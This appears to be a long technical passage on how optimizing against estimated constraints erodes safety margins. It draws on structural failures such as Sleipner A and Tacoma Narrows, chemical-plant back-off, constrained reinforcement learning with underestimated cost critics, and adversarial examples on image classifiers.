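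Another way to limit erosion is to include the imperfection in the optimization. Lillico and colleagues looked for the lightest aluminium panel that would carry 69 kilonewtons with a bow of 1/500 of its length in either direction. They designed the skin between the stiffeners to buckle first, at about 60% of that load. In a detailed computer model of their test, a flat panel failed at 70.8 kilonewtons and one with the less favourable bow at 65.4, a loss of 8%. Shen and Wadee's column lost far more to a bow half as large relative to its length, though the two structures also differ in other ways. The bowed panel still fell 5% short of its target. An earlier design tool estimated that the same panel would reach 68.3 kilonewtons. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues loaded five optimized panels until they collapsed, and the different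 kinds of buckling interacted significantly in every one.

### A truss for a single load

An optimized structure can also be weak against loads that the designer left out. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a truss, a framework of thin bars, to stick out from a wall and hold up one given load. The bars could connect any points on a 9-by-9 grid, and their total weight was fixed. They aimed to minimize the compliance, which measures how far the truss gives way under its load.

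The results were scaled so that the best truss had a compliance of 1 under the planned load. Under a different load only 1% as large, its compliance was 17. Compliance grows with the square of the load, so for loads of equal size the truss was about 170,000 times as flexible in the second case, and a gust of wind would make it collapse.

The objective did not reward preventing this. A brace that carries none of the planned load does not improve the objective, and its material could be used to thicken another bar. The optimizer therefore leaves out any such bracing that a cautious engineer would have included out of habit. A less thoroughly optimized truss would probably have kept some of it.

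Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then designed a robust truss, using the approach they had applied to linear programs. They kept the 12 grid points that the first truss used and required the new truss to be stiff under a set of loads that included the planned load and any load at those points up to 10% as large. The worst compliance over this set was more than 3,360 for the first truss and 1.003 for the robust one. Under the planned load, the robust truss had a compliance of 1.002, which made it about 0.2% less stiff than the first truss.

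Engineers normally check a structure against many loads, and few would build the first truss. But the example shows that improving the stated objective by a fraction of a percent can remove nearly all of a structure's resistance to something unstated. A safety factor on the planned load would not have helped, because it would have made the existing bars thicker and still left out the braces.

### Sleipner A

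On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway. The builders were lowering it into the water to prepare for fitting the deck. At a depth of about 65 metres, a wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base broke up as it sank. The total loss was about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of 24 concrete cells, with small triangular spaces between them that were open to the sea. Water in these spaces pressed against the cell walls. Engineers had calculated the forces with a finite-element model, but its elements were too large and badly shaped where the walls met. An investigation by the Norwegian research organization SINTEF found that the model had underestimated the shear stress (the stress that makes one part of a wall slide past another) by 47%. The reinforcement in the critical zone was also poorly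 anchored. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres.

This is a case of a misestimated constraint. The engineers knew that the walls had to resist shear and checked whether they did, but they underestimated the shear stress by 47%. The true stress was therefore 1.9 times the calculated one, so an overall safety factor of 1.5 would not have been enough.

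Plain error was the main cause. Nothing in the investigation's findings suggests that anyone had searched through many designs and picked one that happened to do well under the faulty model. Optimization in a broader sense still played a part. The base had to float, so the engineers had reason to avoid unnecessary concrete, and they sized the walls and their reinforcement according to the calculated forces. If they had chosen much thicker walls for some other reason, the same mistake might have gone unnoticed.

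A large structure also has a selection effect that doesn't require a search. Because every part is under load, the structure fails where the calculation most overestimates the safety margin. Suppose a structure has 1,000 sections, each trimmed until it has a one-in-10,000 chance of being too weak. If the errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one section fails. In an untrimmed structure, most sections have strength to spare, and only a few contribute to the risk.

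### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 68 km/h. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse for the US government and concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941) that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces engineers usually considered, including steady wind pressure. It failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy from motion.

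K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan explained the final, twisting motion in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure, and Undergraduate Physics Textbooks* (1991). Many textbooks treat it as resonance, in which gusts push a bridge in time with its natural rhythm. In fact the twisting of the deck changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow twisted it further. In simplified form, the angle θ of the deck follows

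Iθ″ + [c − a(U)]θ′ + kθ = 0,

where I is the deck's resistance to being set in rotation, k is its stiffness, c is the friction that damps the motion, and a(U) is the effect of the air at wind speed U. While c is larger than a(U), every twist dies away. Once the wind is strong enough for a(U) to exceed c, even the smallest twist grows.

The designers calculated the static wind pressure adequately but omitted the constraint on the sign of c − a(U). They could have doubled the safety factor on static pressure without checking that sign. An engineer can correct a misestimated constraint by adding a margin of the right size, but can't apply a margin to a constraint that is missing from the analysis.

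Saving money had more to do with this failure than with Sleipner A. State engineers had planned to stiffen the deck with trusses 7.6 metres deep. The consulting engineer Leon Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders 2.4 metres deep, which were cheaper and, by the taste of the time, more elegant. The main span was 350 times as long as the girders were deep, compared with a ratio of 168 on the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937. The static theory of suspension bridges gave no reason to pay for more stiffness, because the weight of the cables and deck already kept a long span steady under traffic.

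Older bridges had satisfied the missing constraint by accident, because the deep trusses that engineers gave them for other reasons also made the decks stiff enough to withstand the wind. As designers removed material they had calculated was unnecessary, they came closer to a limit that their calculations left out. The truss optimizer removed its bracing in the same way, although the designers were making trade-offs by judgement rather than running an algorithm. A search that the known constraints don't stop will eventually run into an unknown one. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 10 metres deep.

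### Do safety factors solve the problem?

In most cases, safety factors nearly prevent failure at the constraint boundary. Large aircraft rarely break up under loads within their limits, and ordinary buildings rarely collapse without a gross error or an extreme event. A 50% margin is far larger than the 0.1% errors that ruined solutions to linear programs. It also deals well with a pure selection effect, because with normally distributed errors, choosing safely among a hundred designs instead of one requires only about 1.5 standard deviations of extra margin.

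But the factor comes largely from experience, not from a complete theory of what can go wrong. The 1.5 factor for aircraft dates from the 1930s and has stayed because aircraft built with it were safe. Most of the partial factors in the Eurocodes are likewise based on long experience of building. A factor that has worked for decades must have been large enough to cover the errors in that period's calculations, including those that nobody had identified. This record is strong evidence that the factor is large enough for structures of the same kind, designed in the same way.

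A new design method can change the real safety factor even if the nominal factor stays the same. Suppose an old method ignores some sources of strength and so underestimates capacity by 20%. With a nominal factor of 1.5, the real factor is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. If a more accurate method removes this error, the real factor falls to 1.5. If an optimizer then finds a design whose capacity the new method overestimates by 10%, the real factor is below 1.4. All three structures meet the same rule, but experience with the first is weak evidence about the safety of the third.

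Imperfections can erode the margin in the same way. If a column has a nominal factor of 1.5 against the buckling load of a perfect column, and imperfections reduce its strength by 30%, the real factor is 1.05, which leaves only 5% for unexpected loads and weak material. Engineers therefore usually allow for imperfections separately. For thin shells such as rocket bodies, they multiply the theoretical buckling load by a knockdown factor before applying any safety factor.

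NASA guidelines from the 1960s set the knockdown factor close to the worst results in a large collection of older tests. For a cylinder whose radius is 1,000 times its wall thickness, they allow only 22% of the theoretical load in compression. *On Establishing Buckling Knockdowns for Imperfection-Sensitive Shell Structures* (2018) describes efforts to revise such factors, which many engineers consider far too cautious for well-made shells. An overly cautious factor makes the wall heavier than necessary, and each extra kilogram reduces the payload by a kilogram.

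Engineers can reasonably reduce a margin if measurements show that modern shells are rounder than those in the old tests, but the new factor is then valid only for shells like the ones measured. The 2018 paper gives one example of a condition that can change, which is how firmly a shell's ends are held against rotation. This strongly affects the final strength of a shell that dimples locally before it buckles as a whole. A shell tested between rigid plates could therefore carry more load than the same shell in a rocket.

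A long record of success can also be misleading. *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), by P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker, compared several famous bridge failures, including those at Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows. In their account, engineers repeatedly made a successful type of bridge longer or lighter, until an effect that had been too small to matter in earlier versions caused a collapse. This explanation is plausible because engineers can tell from a standing structure that its margin was large enough, but not how much of it was left. However, the cases were chosen because the bridges failed, so they can't show how often confidence leads to failure.

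Sleipner A failed because of a bad calculation, even though it was a fairly routine member of a family of concrete platforms, some of which stood in much deeper water. Its builders' experience did not protect them from the error. Independent checks and load tests are better suited to finding this kind of error than a larger safety factor is. A test can also reveal a constraint nobody thought of, provided that its conditions are close enough to those in service. For example, a static test of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would not have revealed its instability in wind.

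### Margins set by measurement

Operators of chemical plants and refineries have an advantage over bridge designers because they can keep measuring how close they are to a limit. The most profitable setting is often near a maximum temperature or pressure, but the actual value fluctuates around the setting. Operators therefore choose a setting below the maximum by a margin called the back-off, which they base on the measured variation.

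Suppose a reactor must stay below 200 °C and its temperature is normally distributed around the setting with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A setting of 196 °C keeps it below the limit 97.7% of the time. If a better controller halves the standard deviation, a setting of 198 °C gives the same protection. The benefit of the controller is two degrees multiplied by the shadow price of the temperature limit. For a limit that the plant must never exceed, such as one that protects a vessel from bursting, the operators would need a larger back-off and a separate emergency shutdown.

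The search for a better setting must itself be safe. Bunin, François and Bonvin (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes*, deal with plants whose true costs and constraints are unknown, and where breaking a hard limit could damage equipment. One of their conditions restricts the size of each step according to the remaining distance to the limit. Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees below its limit, the optimizer proposes raising the feed rate by 8 units, and each unit can add at most 2 degrees. The full step could add 16 degrees, so the operators may take only 10/16 of it, or 5 units. If the temperature then rises by only 5 degrees, they can take another, smaller step.

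This method needs a reliable upper bound on how quickly the temperature can rise, but not an accurate model of the plant. If the bound is too low, a step can break the limit, and if it is much too high, the steps become so small that the plant improves slowly. Near a limit, the method also depends on estimating which direction leads away from it. Bunin and colleagues show that when these estimates are too uncertain, there may be no step that is certain to lower the cost and stay safe, in which case the search stops short of the best setting.

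Like the factory that always runs close to its emissions limit, such a plant has most of its data near the boundary, so its operators can estimate ordinary variation well there. But a back-off based on a normal month accounts only for that month's disturbances. It provides no particular protection against a failed cooling pump, or against a runaway reaction at a temperature the plant has never reached.

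## Reinforcement learning agents with a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a reward for each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. If some actions are dangerous, designers can set a limit on the harm the agent may cause. The agent usually starts without information about which actions are harmful, so it has to learn the constraint while optimizing against it.

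### Reward, cost and limit

The standard model for such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action aₜ according to its policy π, which is usually a neural network. The environment returns a reward rₜ, a cost cₜ and a new state, which depends only on the current state and action. A robot might earn reward for moving towards a goal and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a danger zone.

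Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward over an episode, meaning one complete run, and J_C(π) the expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Many algorithms also multiply rewards and costs that lie t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost when it left a safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot accumulated very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to collect any reward.

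### An adjustable price on cost

The Lagrangian method finds the penalty automatically. It combines the two goals in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as a price on cost. The algorithm first estimates the reward and cost of the current policy. It then changes the policy slightly to increase reward minus λ times cost. Finally it updates the price,

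λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d)),

where Ĵ_C is the estimated cost and α is a step size. The price rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Then the cycle starts again.

Suppose a warehouse robot can earn more by driving faster, but then has more near-collisions. If the best reward it can earn with an average of c near-collisions per episode is 20√c, its best choice at price λ is c = 100/λ². With a limit of 25, a starting price of 1 and a step size of 0.02, the method proceeds as follows, assuming that the robot adapts fully to each new price:

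| Round | Price | Near-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 20.8 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 25 |

The robot ends up exactly at the limit, and the final Lagrange multiplier is the limit's shadow price. In the first round, however, the robot had four times the permitted number of near-collisions. The Lagrangian method is designed only to produce a policy that meets the limit at the end of training, and doesn't guarantee that the policies tried along the way will meet it.

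In practice, agents adapt slowly to a new penalty weight, so the weight tends to overshoot in both directions. A 2020 refinement called PID Lagrangian reduces these swings by also accounting for how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast it is rising.

If the robot's estimate of its own cost is 20% too low, the penalty weight settles when the estimated cost is 25 and the true cost is about 31. Further training won't correct this unless it also corrects the estimate.

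### What a limit on the average permits

Even if average cost is estimated perfectly, a limit on it allows many individual episodes to exceed that limit. If episode costs vary symmetrically around an average of 25, half of them are above 25. The share can be much higher, since 96% of episodes could cost 26 if the other 4% cost nothing.

The average also doesn't distinguish many small harms from a few large ones. A policy that has a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest meets a limit of 25. The limit guarantees that at most one episode in ten has a cost of 250 or more, but that may not be enough if a cost of 250 means a wrecked robot. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticize the usual limit for this reason and propose also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. Kim and Jang found the same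 weakness in maintenance plans whose expected cost was within the budget.

### How learned costs become too low

To choose actions, the agent needs to know their later consequences as well as their immediate cost. It therefore trains a second network, the cost critic, to estimate Q_C(s, a), the expected total future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The critic learns partly from its own predictions. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for (s, a) towards

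c + γ Q_C(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there.

Q-learning, a similar procedure for rewards, uses the highest estimate among the possible next actions, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse at every step. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed in 1993 that using the highest estimate makes the learned values too high on average.

For costs the bias has the opposite sign. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that whenever the price λ is above zero, the algorithm changes the policy to reduce the estimated cost. If the critic's errors εₐ average zero, then

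E[minₐ (Q_C(s, a) + εₐ)] ≤ minₐ Q_C(s, a).

The action that looks cheapest is on average more expensive than it looks.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a reward of 12 and no cost, or any of four shortcuts, each with a reward of 30 and a true future cost of 20. If each unit of cost subtracts 1 from the reward, a shortcut is worth 10, so the robot should take the safe route. But the critic's estimates of the four costs have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and a shortcut looks better than the safe route if its estimated cost is below 18. Any one shortcut has a 16% chance of looking better, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 50%. The lowest of the four estimates averages 17.9.

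The critic then passes this low estimate back to earlier states. If the robot makes five such choices in a row before it incurs the cost, each among four equally costly actions with new errors, the underestimate grows from 2.1 to 10.3 (ignoring the discount). At the start of the chain, the critic's estimate is only about half the true cost. In a real network, neighbouring estimates share much of their error, which weakens the effect.

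This selection effect arises at the constraint boundary because it depends on the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily the policy weighs estimated cost. When the limit is slack, the multiplier falls to zero and the policy ignores the critic's cost estimates, so it can't favour actions because the critic underestimates their cost. When the limit is active, the multiplier that holds the agent at the limit also makes the policy favour actions with low cost estimates.

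Wu and colleagues point out that errors in cost estimates also do more damage than errors in reward estimates. An agent can improve its policy with badly wrong reward estimates if they rank the actions correctly. But the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, d. If the true cost is slightly above d and the estimate is slightly below, the algorithm lowers the penalty on cost when it should raise it.

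### Agents that reuse old data

Off-policy algorithms store experience from earlier versions of the policy and learn from it many times. This reduces the number of trials needed, which is valuable when each trial is risky, but the stored data may contain little information about what the current policy does.

Wu and colleagues measured the resulting bias in SAC-Lag, which combines an off-policy algorithm with the Lagrangian method. At intervals during training on two simulated tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its actual cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

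Their remedy is to train four or six critics on the same data, with different starting weights, and to replace the single estimate by

mean of the critics + k × standard deviation of the critics.

The critics disagree most where data are scarce, so the margin is largest there. It has the same form as the margin in a chance constraint. Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 in all but one task. Larger values generally reduced the cost, but very large ones also limited the reward. With k = 0, the agents exceeded their cost limits much more often, and they never learned an acceptable policy in two tasks where a robot had to press the right buttons among obstacles.

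To recover some of the reward, Wu and colleagues added a penalty that damps the policy's swings around the limit. The agent then gathers most of its data close to its current solution, so the critics' estimates become more similar there and the margin shrinks. In their two example tasks, the cautious estimate gradually approached the true cost. The estimates near the boundary improved when the agent spent its time there, which is the opposite of what the accuracy claim implies.

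Several critics can still make the same error. In one of the button tasks, the estimate that was meant to be cautious was not above the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of costs in that task, which makes them hard to learn. Critics trained on very few examples of costs will all tend to predict no cost.

They also tested the method on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The policy set bids for advertising slots and had to maximize what the advertisers paid, while giving each of them a target return on the money. The platform kept the policy fixed for a week at a time and updated it from the recorded bids, so mistakes could last for days. The results for the fourth week were:

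| Method | Payments (scaled) | Violations of the target return |
|---|---|---|
| Several critics with a margin | 226 | 17.3% |
| CUP | 96 | 19.5% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 58 | 23.1% |
| CVPO | 51 | 20.5% |
| WCSAC | 26 | 22.7% |

The method with the margin had the highest payments and the fewest violations, but its violation rate was still about one in six. The trial didn't include the same method without the margin, so its results don't show how much the margin contributed.

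*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that off-policy Lagrangian methods still often exceed their cost limits because they underestimate costs, and that the field lacks a principled way for such agents to explore within a cost limit.

### Agents that learn from fresh episodes

An on-policy algorithm collects new episodes with the current policy before each update, which should weaken the bias. If the policy moves towards an action whose cost has been underestimated, the next batch of episodes will include its true cost.

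Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, uses such episodes and also restricts how far the policy can move in one update. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet two conditions. The predicted cost must be at most d, and the average KL divergence from the old policy, a measure of how much the probabilities of the actions have changed, must be at most δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's true cost then satisfies

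J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that the new choice of action would cause if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. Small steps help because the old policy's data are still informative about a policy that behaves almost the same way. Bunin and colleagues restricted the steps of a chemical plant for a similar reason.

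The guarantee is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. It also assumes exact calculations, whereas the practical algorithm uses sampled data and linear approximations. Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend a "factor of safety". In most of their experiments, they also added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost, which tightens the constraint.

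In simulations with three kinds of robot, CPO brought this tightened cost almost exactly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often ended above or below it. Agents trained without a limit exceeded it, so the constraint did restrict the agents that had one. These results are clear evidence for the boundary claim. The added cost almost fully made up for CPO's approximation errors, but even without it, CPO nearly met the true limit.

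CPO did worse on harder problems. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes in every episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 18 of these environments to compare CPO with Lagrangian versions of two standard on-policy algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The table gives average results at the end of training as multiples of the result for PPO without a limit:

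| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost. CPO, the only method with a theoretical bound on its violations, removed only about 40%. A natural explanation is that CPO's approximations were too crude for these tasks, while the Lagrangian methods keep increasing the penalty while the measured cost is above the limit. The Lagrangian methods also collected only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the unconstrained agents collected their reward by ignoring the hazards, but the table doesn't show how much reward a perfect agent could have collected within the limit.

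These results count against the claim that optimizing against an estimated constraint always fails at the boundary. The Lagrangian agents optimized against a noisy estimate and still came close to meeting the limit, because they regularly measured the cost of their actual behavior.

But fresh data do not remove the critic's bias. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested CPO and PID Lagrangian in several simulated environments. They compared the critic's estimates with the current policy's average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that both methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost during training. Wu and colleagues ran five on-policy algorithms for 5 million steps, and none kept to the limit in every task.

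These findings are compatible with the good results of Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. On-policy algorithms can measure the total cost directly from new episodes, but they still rely on the critic to predict which changes in behaviour will raise or lower it. After a violation, the algorithm uses the measured cost to correct the Lagrange multiplier, but the critic still pushes the policy towards actions whose cost it underestimates. This should lead to repeated violations during training, even if the final policy is acceptable.

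Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores unsafe states from recent episodes and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. It reduces the extra cost when the critic's estimate is higher than the cost in sampled episodes. They tested it for 10 million training steps on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25. In the running tasks, the agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned at least as much reward as other methods designed to avoid all violations. In the navigation tasks, MICE had far fewer violations than the comparison methods and similar or higher rewards.

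They also tried replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. This lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3. One possible reason is that adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change which action has the lowest estimated cost, so the agent still prefers the actions whose costs it underestimates most. The simulators reported every cost exactly. A robot that has to infer from its sensors whether it has done harm would face another source of error, as would an agent whose designers train the cost function on human judgements.

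When violations are tolerable, feedback can justify using optimistic estimates of the constraints. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method for problems such as drug discovery, where each test is expensive. The method considers any candidate that could plausibly meet the limits, tests the most promising one and updates its estimates. An optimistic error usually leads to only one failed experiment, whereas a cautious search might never test a good candidate near the limit.

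### Errors that make a planner too cautious

Some agents plan ahead with a model of how their actions will move them. They must estimate both the limit and where each plan leads, and errors in the two estimates can have different effects. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* tests such an agent in six scenarios, two of which appeared earlier as examples of excess caution and repeated violations. The agent generates many random paths, discards those that appear to break a constraint, and generates new paths similar to the best of the rest.

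The table gives the planner's smallest distances from the goal, from the disc it had to avoid, and from the edge of the workspace it had to stay in. A negative distance from the disc or the edge is a violation.

| Scenario | Distance to goal | Distance to disc | Distance to edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner that doesn't filter by constraint | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 |
| Exact distances and exact motion | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
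| Distances learned by a neural network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Network trained only to the left of the disc | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact distances with random noise added | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact distances, but an 80% error in speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

The planner did as well with a well-trained network as with exact distances. With the poorly trained network or random noise, it stopped far from the goal and never broke a constraint. The error in speed led to violations in three of five runs. The planner had chosen a path that was safe according to its model, but the robot did not follow it.

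One likely reason for the excess caution is that a path passes only if every step on it looks safe, although the random noise was as likely to make a point look safe as unsafe. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.35, and the planner normally looked eight steps ahead. The lowest of eight independent errors of that size averages −0.50, so a path that keeps a constant distance from the disc appears, on average, to come half a unit closer than it does. This selection effect makes the planner more cautious. The search still favours paths whose errors make them look safer, but the errors have to be favourable at every step.

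The planner also ranks the passing paths by their margin on the last constraint in its list. If that constraint is a safety limit, the planner ranks paths far from the boundary highest. Under the same noise, an agent that maximizes reward right up to the limit might have violated it.

The two kinds of error are also more alike than they seem. The planner estimates whether a sequence of actions is safe, and a wrong speed makes that estimate wrong even if every distance is exact. The error in speed affected all candidate paths in much the same way, so requiring every step to look safe gave little protection against it.

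In a second task from the same work, a robot had to push a block past a forbidden zone that blocked its lane. The planner that gave priority to avoiding the zone spent 0.5% of the time inside it with an exact simulator, and 10.4% when it had to learn both the motion and the constraints from images. But the planner that gave priority to staying in the lane spent less time outside it when learning from images, 3.2% compared with 10.3% with the simulator. The results varied widely between the 20 runs of each version, and the planner that learned from images apparently also considered fewer candidate paths. These results don't show that errors always lead to more violations, or always to more caution.

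### What protection costs in reward

Every remedy gives up some reward if the estimates were already accurate. Suppose the warehouse robot's near-collisions per episode are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 at any speed, and the robot knows their average exactly. Its designers can lower the limit on the average from 25 to 20, the simplest form of constraint tightening. They can also limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. *TRC* (2023) modifies CPO to limit conditional value at risk.

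Designers can also limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds 25. If they assume that costs are normally distributed, a 5% limit requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations. If they know only the mean and standard deviation, they can use Cantelli's inequality, from which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes its name. The inequality holds for any distribution, but it requires a margin of 4.36 standard deviations.

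| Limit | Average near-collisions | Reward | Episodes above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 25 | 25 | 100 | 50% |
| Average at most 20 | 20 | 89 | 16% |
| 5% chance, normal distribution | 16.8 | 82 | 5% |
| Worst tenth averages at most 25 | 16.2 | 81 | 4% |
| 5% chance, any distribution | 3.2 | 36 | at most 5% |

Reducing the share of bad episodes from half to a twentieth lowers the robot's reward by less than a fifth if the designers know the distribution, and by nearly two thirds if they don't.

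A limit on the worst episodes would reject the policy that has a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten, which a limit on the average accepts. But the agent has to estimate the cost of rare events, for which it has the least data. WCSAC, a method of this kind in the advertising trial, focused on the worst tenth of outcomes. It had more violations than the method with several critics and collected about a ninth of the payments. Wu and colleagues suspect that its learned estimate of the cost's variance was unstable.

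Pessimistic estimates can reduce reward less than a uniformly tighter limit does because they raise the estimated cost most where the agent knows least. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the agent recovered most of the lost reward as disagreement between the critics shrank. That recovery depends on new data. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records can't try an action to find out whether it is safe. For such agents, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) proposes raising the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a chosen threshold. This protects the agent from actions whose estimated cost would be low only because the records don't cover them, but it also discourages unfamiliar actions that are safe.

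## Adversarial examples and search against a learned model

A reinforcement-learning agent exploits errors in its cost estimates gradually, as training changes its behaviour, whereas a search that directly adjusts a learned model's input can find errors in a single step. Researchers have studied such searches most closely on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a class such as "cat" or "ship".

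An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers, and let δ be the change. The classifier must assign x + δ to a wrong class, and no number may change by more than a fixed amount ε:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually set ε to 8.

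This size limit can be checked exactly by subtracting one picture from the other. It is therefore more like an investor's ban on short sales than a cap on volatility, which depends on an estimate. The classifier's label is uncertain because it is only an estimate of what the picture shows.

The size limit is also a proxy for the requirement that the picture still look the same to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can break the limit, though hardly anyone would notice. The limit can also be too loose. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small study with human judges that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fitted their original label. It isn't clear that the classifier was wrong in those cases.

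### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple classifier has this weakness. A linear classifier gives a picture the score

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

and chooses between two classes according to whether the score is positive. A change δ moves the score by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. Each term depends on only one δᵢ, so a search can deal with the inputs one at a time. To raise the score as much as possible, it sets δᵢ to +ε where wᵢ is positive and to −ε where wᵢ is negative. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

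ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = εnm.

The worst change then moves every input as far as the limit allows, so it lies at a corner of the permitted region, like the solution to a linear program.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, every weight is +1 or −1, and each input may change by 0.01. The search shifts the score by 10. If coin tosses decide the sign of each change instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and their sum averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. If a picture's score is 3 units from the boundary between the classes, random changes of this size would carry it across less than once in 10²⁰ tries. The search can carry it across by changing each input by just over 0.003.

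The ratio between the two shifts is √n, so it grows from about 32 for a thousand inputs to 1,000 for a million. As with fixed and optimized portfolios, the model is the same in both cases, and only the search makes it unreliable.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after each pixel had moved by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read such digits without difficulty. For a neural network, the method uses the slope of the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) in place of the weights:

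δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits this formula produced, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network trained on digits with random changes of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of the formula's digits.

The formula treats the network as linear near the picture, which isn't strictly true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks respond along the line between a picture and its adversarial version, and found more bends in that direction than in random ones. But a response with many small bends can rise fairly steadily, so the linear calculation may still be a useful approximation.

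### Rare errors or common ones

The coin-tossing example suggests that search finds extremely rare errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that they are the nearest members of a large group. Classifiers also make mistakes when somebody adds heavy random noise to a picture. Suppose normal noise with standard deviation σ in every input makes a linear classifier err at a rate μ. The nearest error is then at a distance of

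d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula holds because only the part of the noise that points straight towards the classifier's boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of σ however many inputs there are.

If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, away. The noise is therefore 24 times as large as the smallest change that causes an error, yet it causes one only 1% of the time. Making the classifier more accurate in noise helps surprisingly little. If the error rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would only double, to 0.48.

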